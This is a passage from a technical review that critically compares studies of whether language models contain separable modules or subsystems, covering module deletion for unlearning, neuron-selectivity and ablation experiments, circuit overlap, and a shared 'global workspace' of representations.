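The damage is far more selective than with random shares, which is good evidence of specialisation but not that a domain's knowledge is confined to its module. The average error of the 8-billion-parameter model was 1.73 before any deletion, so an increase of 0.156 leaves most of its ability intact. The two Qwen models had also learned about subjects such as law and medicine before Meng and colleagues assigned any modules, and that knowledge could be anywhere in the weights. Measuring the leakage would require a comparison with a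 model trained without the domain, as was done for SGTM and GRAM.

### Separate after deletion, connected before it

Even zero leakage would not show that the parts work separately when they run together. The test measures what remains after a part is deleted, and deleting the part also removes every signal it was sending to the others. In GRAM, the modules write to the same residual stream as the core, so the core's later layers can read anything a module adds. A virology module could therefore change the model's answers about cybersecurity whenever it is on, even if deleting it removes all of the model's virology knowledge.

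The best available evidence on this kind of cross-talk comes from switching on several modules at once. With all four of GRAM's modules on, the model predicted virology text about as well as with the virology module alone. Switching on all the LoRA adapters together made performance worse in every domain. GRAM's result is reassuring, but an average error could hide changes that cancel out or affect only a few answers. A fuller test would switch each module on and off while testing the model on every other domain, record how many answers change, and use probes to see what the core picks up from each module.

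EMO offers a hint that parts can interfere with each other even when each works well alone. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a set of 32 experts separately from the rest of the model, then put the set back. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the 32 experts by themselves. The other experts may have interfered with these 32, or the router may have sent some tokens to other experts instead.

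A model may also be able to infer missing knowledge from what it kept. In GRAM's story experiment, the filtered models were trained without any stories about deadlines, yet they predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did after 65 per cent of its training, because the other stories contained most of what they needed. GRAM's score of 0.61 therefore reveals no extra leakage compared with filtering, but the model still had considerable ability. This remaining ability may matter more for dangerous subjects. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, so removing only the texts about weapons may not be enough. A user could also supply the missing facts in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as filtering.

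In the Wikipedia experiment, removing medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology raised the penalty on biology only from 95 to 96 per cent, so these related subjects seem to have helped the model little. But a model with 254 million parameters is poor at reasoning from one fact to another. A more capable model might deduce much more from the same articles, and prediction error on biology text would be a crude measure of this. A direct test would be to ask the model questions whose answers appear only in the deleted subject but can be deduced from the retained ones.

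## Judging claims that language models contain separate subsystems

Most language models train without imposed boundaries, so any subsystems must form by themselves. Two studies from August 2026 looked for such subsystems and seem to disagree. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues conclude that models use largely distinct neurons for language and for three kinds of reasoning. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee found separate neurons for different languages but not for different academic subjects.

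### Four domains in six large models

Han and colleagues took their four domains from neuroscience, which has linked each to a different brain network. For each of the 46 tasks, they ranked the MLP neurons by attribution patching, using paired prompts such as "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost the competition". They kept the top 0.1 per cent (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model).

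The average overlap (intersection over union) was 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for two tasks in different domains. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their neurons, which is about 23 per cent within a domain and 6 per cent across domains. Random sets of this size would share 0.1 per cent. So tasks in different domains share far more neurons than random sets would, but even tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons.

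For the ablation test, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and ran a different task, giving those neurons the activations they would have on the other prompt in the pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The results by domain, with losses in percentage points, were:

| Domain (number of tasks) | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Own neurons ablated: loss on own tasks | Own neurons ablated: loss on other domains | Other domains' neurons ablated: loss on own tasks |
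|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (8) | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning (20) | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning (9) | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning (9) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The average of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally would give 19.1. Language is well separated, since its cross-domain losses are about 2 per cent of the within-domain loss. For physical reasoning, they are about a quarter of the within-domain loss. For social reasoning, they are a quarter in one direction and nearly half in the other, and neither difference from the within-domain loss is statistically significant. The evidence for a separate social subsystem is therefore much weaker than the overall average suggests.

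The separation also depends on how many neurons count as important. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.05 per cent reduced performance by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points across domains. Ablating the top 5 per cent reduced it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. These results fit a model with a small group of specialised neurons and many others that are shared by several domains.

The losses are smaller with mean ablation, which removes information without pushing the model toward the wrong answer. In the same model, changing the physical-reasoning neurons this way lowered performance on physical tasks by 1.8 points, and changing other domains' neurons lowered it by 0.9. For social tasks, the losses were 1.9 and 1.0. Language still separated clearly, with a loss of 6.2 points from changing its own neurons and 0.3 from changing the others.

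All these tests can miss neurons that the domains share. Attribution overlooks neurons that are equally active on both prompts, and swapping their activations changes nothing. Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, so the sets may leave out neurons that matter at earlier tokens. A large system for reading text could therefore serve all four domains without appearing in the overlaps or the ablations.

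### Whether similar wording explains the groups

Tasks in the same domain often look alike. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. Han and colleagues therefore checked whether the groups reflected the prompts instead of the model's reasoning.

First, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The model got both prompts in a pair right 77 per cent of the time on language, but 3 to 9 per cent of the time on the three kinds of reasoning. Independent guesses on the reasoning tasks would get both right 25 per cent of the time. Within-domain overlap was 2.67 times the cross-domain overlap. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant. They conclude that the finer divisions appear only in models that can do the tasks.

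The GPT-2 control is weaker than it appears because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both prompts. That left little correct behaviour for attribution to explain, so the resulting rankings may be mostly noise. GPT-2 is also at least 190 times smaller than the other models. An early training checkpoint of one of the large models would be a closer comparison.

The second control is more convincing. Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by neuron overlap, and the clusters matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. Clustering by prompt similarity matched the domains less well, with an index of 0.39 for sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a sentence's meaning), 0.36 for word vectors and 0.12 for shared vocabulary. Similar wording is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

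They also tested whether belonging to the same domain predicts neuron overlap after controlling for prompt similarity. It did for every similarity measure, but the coefficient was 0.14 when they controlled for sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other measures. In these tasks, the subject matter of the sentences is hard to separate from the kind of reasoning they require. New tasks that express social reasoning in physical vocabulary, and physical reasoning in social vocabulary, would separate the two better.

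### Subjects and languages in three smaller models

Armstrong and colleagues chose neurons by their activity. If M is a neuron's average absolute activation on a domain's text, its share for domain d is

share = M_d / (sum of M over all the domains).

With four domains, a neuron with no preference has a 25 per cent share for each. Armstrong and colleagues counted a neuron as strongly selective if one domain's share exceeded 60 per cent. They applied this rule to four groups of academic subjects, and then to English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

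None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models was strongly selective for a subject, and for 99 per cent of them the highest share for any one subject was about 39 per cent or less. A linear probe could still identify the subject more than 85 per cent of the time. For languages and code, between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons passed the threshold for strong selectivity.

The ablation test zeroed the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest share for a domain, measured the increase in prediction error, and subtracted the increase from zeroing a random 2 per cent. For languages and code, the result averaged 1.82 to 3.37 nats on the domain's own text, depending on the model, and −0.060 to +0.006 on the other domains. The most extreme case was Chinese in Mistral-7B, where the error rose by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.013 on English. An increase of 8.58 nats divides the probability of a typical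 correct token by about 5,000.

On average, removing a subject's neurons lowered performance on that subject by 12.1 to 18.1 points and on the others by 3.1 to 7.6, although Armstrong and colleagues call the damage matrix for subjects flat. Part of this comes from the elementary-science neurons, whose removal harmed every subject. Losses of at least 12 points after subtracting the random loss are also hard to reconcile with their report that damage to subjects was indistinguishable from random damage at every set size from 0.5 to 20 per cent.

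The low overlap between the language sets, with an intersection over union below 0.3 per cent, is poor evidence of separation. The subject sets overlap by at most 1.6 per cent, and most pairs by less than 0.2 per cent, even though the subjects supposedly have no separate parts. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 1 per cent. The selection rule keeps overlap low because a neuron's shares add up to 1, so a high share for one domain leaves little for the rest.

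The selection rule also favours selective damage, because it picks neurons that are unusually active on Chinese text, and setting them to zero disturbs the network more on Chinese than on English. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) raise a related objection to earlier work in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Some outlier neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, so a search based on activity tends to find them, and zeroing them can wreck a model whatever their function. Armstrong and colleagues reduce this risk by excluding the 0.1 per cent of neurons that are most active overall. Random sets of neurons matched for activity on Chinese text would be a better baseline. The damage from zeroing them might account for some of the 8.58-nat difference, though probably not all of it.

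### The leak from code to mathematics

The language damage matrix is almost perfectly diagonal, but it covers only the prediction of four kinds of text. Armstrong and colleagues also tested the same ablations on 150 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems written in English. The percentages solved were:

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
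| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Removing the code neurons lowered scores by 17.3, 24.0 and 16.0 points more than the random removal did, so these neurons are not just for code. Deleting them to remove a model's programming ability would also remove much of its mathematical ability, although the damage matrix for text prediction does not show this. Han and colleagues group arithmetic with code and likewise found that such tasks share many neurons.

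The scores are noisy. Qwen scored 5.3 points higher, or eight more problems, with random neurons removed than with none removed. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores of around a third on 150 problems has a 95 per cent margin of about 11 points either way. The losses from removing code neurons exceed this margin, but the 10-point loss from removing Llama's Chinese neurons does not. Armstrong and colleagues attribute that loss to Chinese mathematics in Llama's training data, but they assume the make-up of that data without measuring it.

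Qwen's unusually high random baseline makes the loss from removing the code neurons look larger, though they also call the Qwen results conservative because of it. Removing those neurons lowered Qwen's score by 17.3 points relative to the random baseline, but by 12.0 points relative to the intact model. Testing many random sets on more problems would give a firmer estimate.

### What could explain the disagreement

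| | Han and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Language and three kinds of reasoning | Four subject groups; three languages and code |
| Model size | 24 to 123 billion parameters | 1.5 to 7 billion parameters |
| Basis for choosing neurons | Estimated effect on the answer | Share of average activity |
| Tokens measured | Last one before the answer | All |
| Neurons in each set | 0.1% | 2% |
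| Replacement activity | Value on the paired prompt | Zero |
| Outcome | Clear separation for language, weaker for physical and social reasoning | Weak separation for subjects, clear separation for languages when predicting text |

The two studies mostly tested different boundaries. A model could have separate neurons for social and formal reasoning but use the same ones for biology and history, because both subjects require it to recall facts and choose an answer.

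The size of the sets could account for much of the remaining difference. Han and colleagues found that within-domain loss in Qwen2.5-32B was 9.0 times the loss on other domains with the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, 4.7 times with the top 1 per cent and 2.6 times with the top 5 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues' highest ratio for subjects was 2.4, with 2 per cent. Han and colleagues would count a ratio of 2.6 as weak separation, but it is close to what Armstrong and colleagues call flat.

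Choosing neurons by activity could also miss specialisation. Most words in a biology question are ordinary English, so averaging over all its tokens dilutes any activity specific to biology, whereas nearly every token of a Chinese text is distinctively Chinese. A neuron can also be equally active in two subjects but affect the answer in only one. This is a serious possibility, because Lange and colleagues found that grouping by response and grouping by effect often give different results.

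Model size is a less likely explanation, because Han and colleagues' ratios show no steady trend between 24 and 123 billion parameters. But the two studies have no model sizes in common, so size could still matter below 24 billion.

Armstrong and colleagues argue that separate sets of neurons form only where the training data differ at the level of tokens, as Chinese and English do. Han and colleagues report separate neurons for physical and social tasks that are both in English, which conflicts with this claim. If those neurons are truly separate, separation doesn't require token-level differences. Neither study varied the training data, so neither shows what causes the separation.

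A decisive experiment would apply both selection rules to both collections of domains in the same models, such as the Qwen2.5 family, which both studies used. The experiment should use sets of the same size and mean ablation, and compare the results with those from many random sets of similar activity. Attribution would require pairs of subject questions, such as two biology questions that differ by one word and have different answers.

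If choosing neurons by attribution separates subjects, Armstrong and colleagues got a negative result because they chose neurons by activity. If both methods of choosing neurons separate kinds of reasoning but not subjects, the studies agree and differ only in the domains they tested. Repeating the experiment on models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using tasks that every model can do, would test the effect of size. If neurons show no separation, researchers should look for it in subspaces, because Saha and colleagues found it there in networks whose neurons showed none.

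### Grammar and the uses of language

Hanna and colleagues examined a broader boundary, between *formal* and *functional* language ability. Formal ability covers grammar, word forms and word meanings, while functional ability covers what people do with language, such as reasoning and recalling facts. One of their formal tasks is to give the plural of an invented word, "trult", and one of their functional tasks is to give a plausible end date for a war that began in 1842.

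Researchers looked for a circuit for each of ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They defined circuits as sets of connections between attention heads, MLPs, inputs and outputs. Each circuit kept the fewest top-ranked connections that preserved at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when all other connections carried activity from an alternative prompt.

The overlaps showed little sign of a boundary between formal and functional tasks. The median intersection over union was 0.15 between circuits for formal tasks, 0.11 between circuits for functional tasks, and 0.11 between the two groups. Overlap was low partly because the circuits differed in size. The circuit for remembering the colours of objects had about four times as many connections as the circuit for subject–verb agreement.

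Hanna and colleagues then ran each task through the circuits for the other tasks. On a scale where 0 is the fully disrupted model and 1 is the intact one, the median score was 0.11 when both the task and the circuit were formal and 0.14 when both were functional. Across the two groups, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Clustering the tasks by which circuits could perform them grouped all the formal tasks together, separate from the functional ones. Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task performance more informative than overlap because overlap counts a trivial connection as much as a vital one.

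These scores are evidence that the groups differ, but not that a single part handles formal language, because a circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another. The test also measures sufficiency, while Han and colleagues' ablations measure necessity.

Every circuit also contained every MLP, and most of the connections common to all the circuits ran between MLPs, at all depths. Removing these connections from the comparison shrank the circuits by at least half but reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. The circuits for arithmetic in symbols and repetition of random tokens also overlapped with those for the formal tasks, by 0.09 on average, so the use of English in other functional tasks doesn't fully explain the overlap.

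Treating a whole MLP as one unit may exaggerate this sharing, because two tasks could use different neurons inside it. Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis on what they call neurons, but these are coordinates of the components' outputs, which Arora and colleagues found to be much poorer units than the neurons inside an MLP. The results are therefore not a direct check on Han and colleagues' neurons.

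### A channel that several kinds of reasoning may share

Parts of a network that use different neurons may still exchange results through a common channel. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a candidate for such a channel in Anthropic's Claude models. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which specialised processes put information into a shared workspace that many other processes can use.

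To find the *J-space*, the researchers calculated a direction at every layer for each token in the vocabulary. Adding activity along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand prompts, to produce that token now or later. The J-space is the set of activity patterns that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce together. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activity.

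One test used eight passages whose language was clear but never named. When the researchers swapped the "Spanish" and "French" directions, Claude identified a Spanish passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence, so different tasks relied on different representations of the passage's language.

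Another test removed the ten strongest directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. At the heaviest setting, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely fell on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. This is only a single dissociation, so differences in task difficulty could contribute to it. But difficulty is a poor explanation for the Spanish–French result, where continuing the text still depended on the same fact.

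The researchers also measured what crosses the J-space's boundary. Answering "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to think of a spider first. Across 90 such questions, swapping only the J-space part of the intermediate concept changed the answer as intended 61 per cent of the time. Swapping only the rest did so 28 per cent of the time, but this fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant J-space activity at its original values. Most of the influence from outside the J-space had therefore passed through it. Researchers could test other proposed boundaries in the same way, by changing one part while holding a suspected channel fixed.

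None of this shows that the rest of the model consists of separate modules, as the paper makes clear. The J-space isn't strictly separate from the rest of the model either, because its directions can together span the whole residual stream and its contents depend on how many directions a researcher allows at once. It matters to Han and colleagues' claim because physical and social reasoning could use different neurons and still read from and write to the same J-space. A researcher could test this by ablating the physical-reasoning neurons during social tasks and measuring how the J-space changes, even when the answers stay the same.

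### Questions to ask about a claimed subsystem

- Which tasks and inputs does the claim cover, and how large a leak would refute it?
- Would the same selection rule produce equally distinct sets for domains that are not separate?
- How quickly does the separation fade as the sets grow?
- What replaced the missing activity, and how much damage did equally active random sets cause?
- What are the losses for each pair of domains, in each direction, before averaging?
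- Which related abilities are missing from the damage matrix, as mathematics was from the one for code?
- Can the part do its task with only the shared units to help it?
- Does the result hold for new tasks with different wording and answer formats?
- What do the parts exchange through channels they share, and what happens when a researcher holds those channels fixed?
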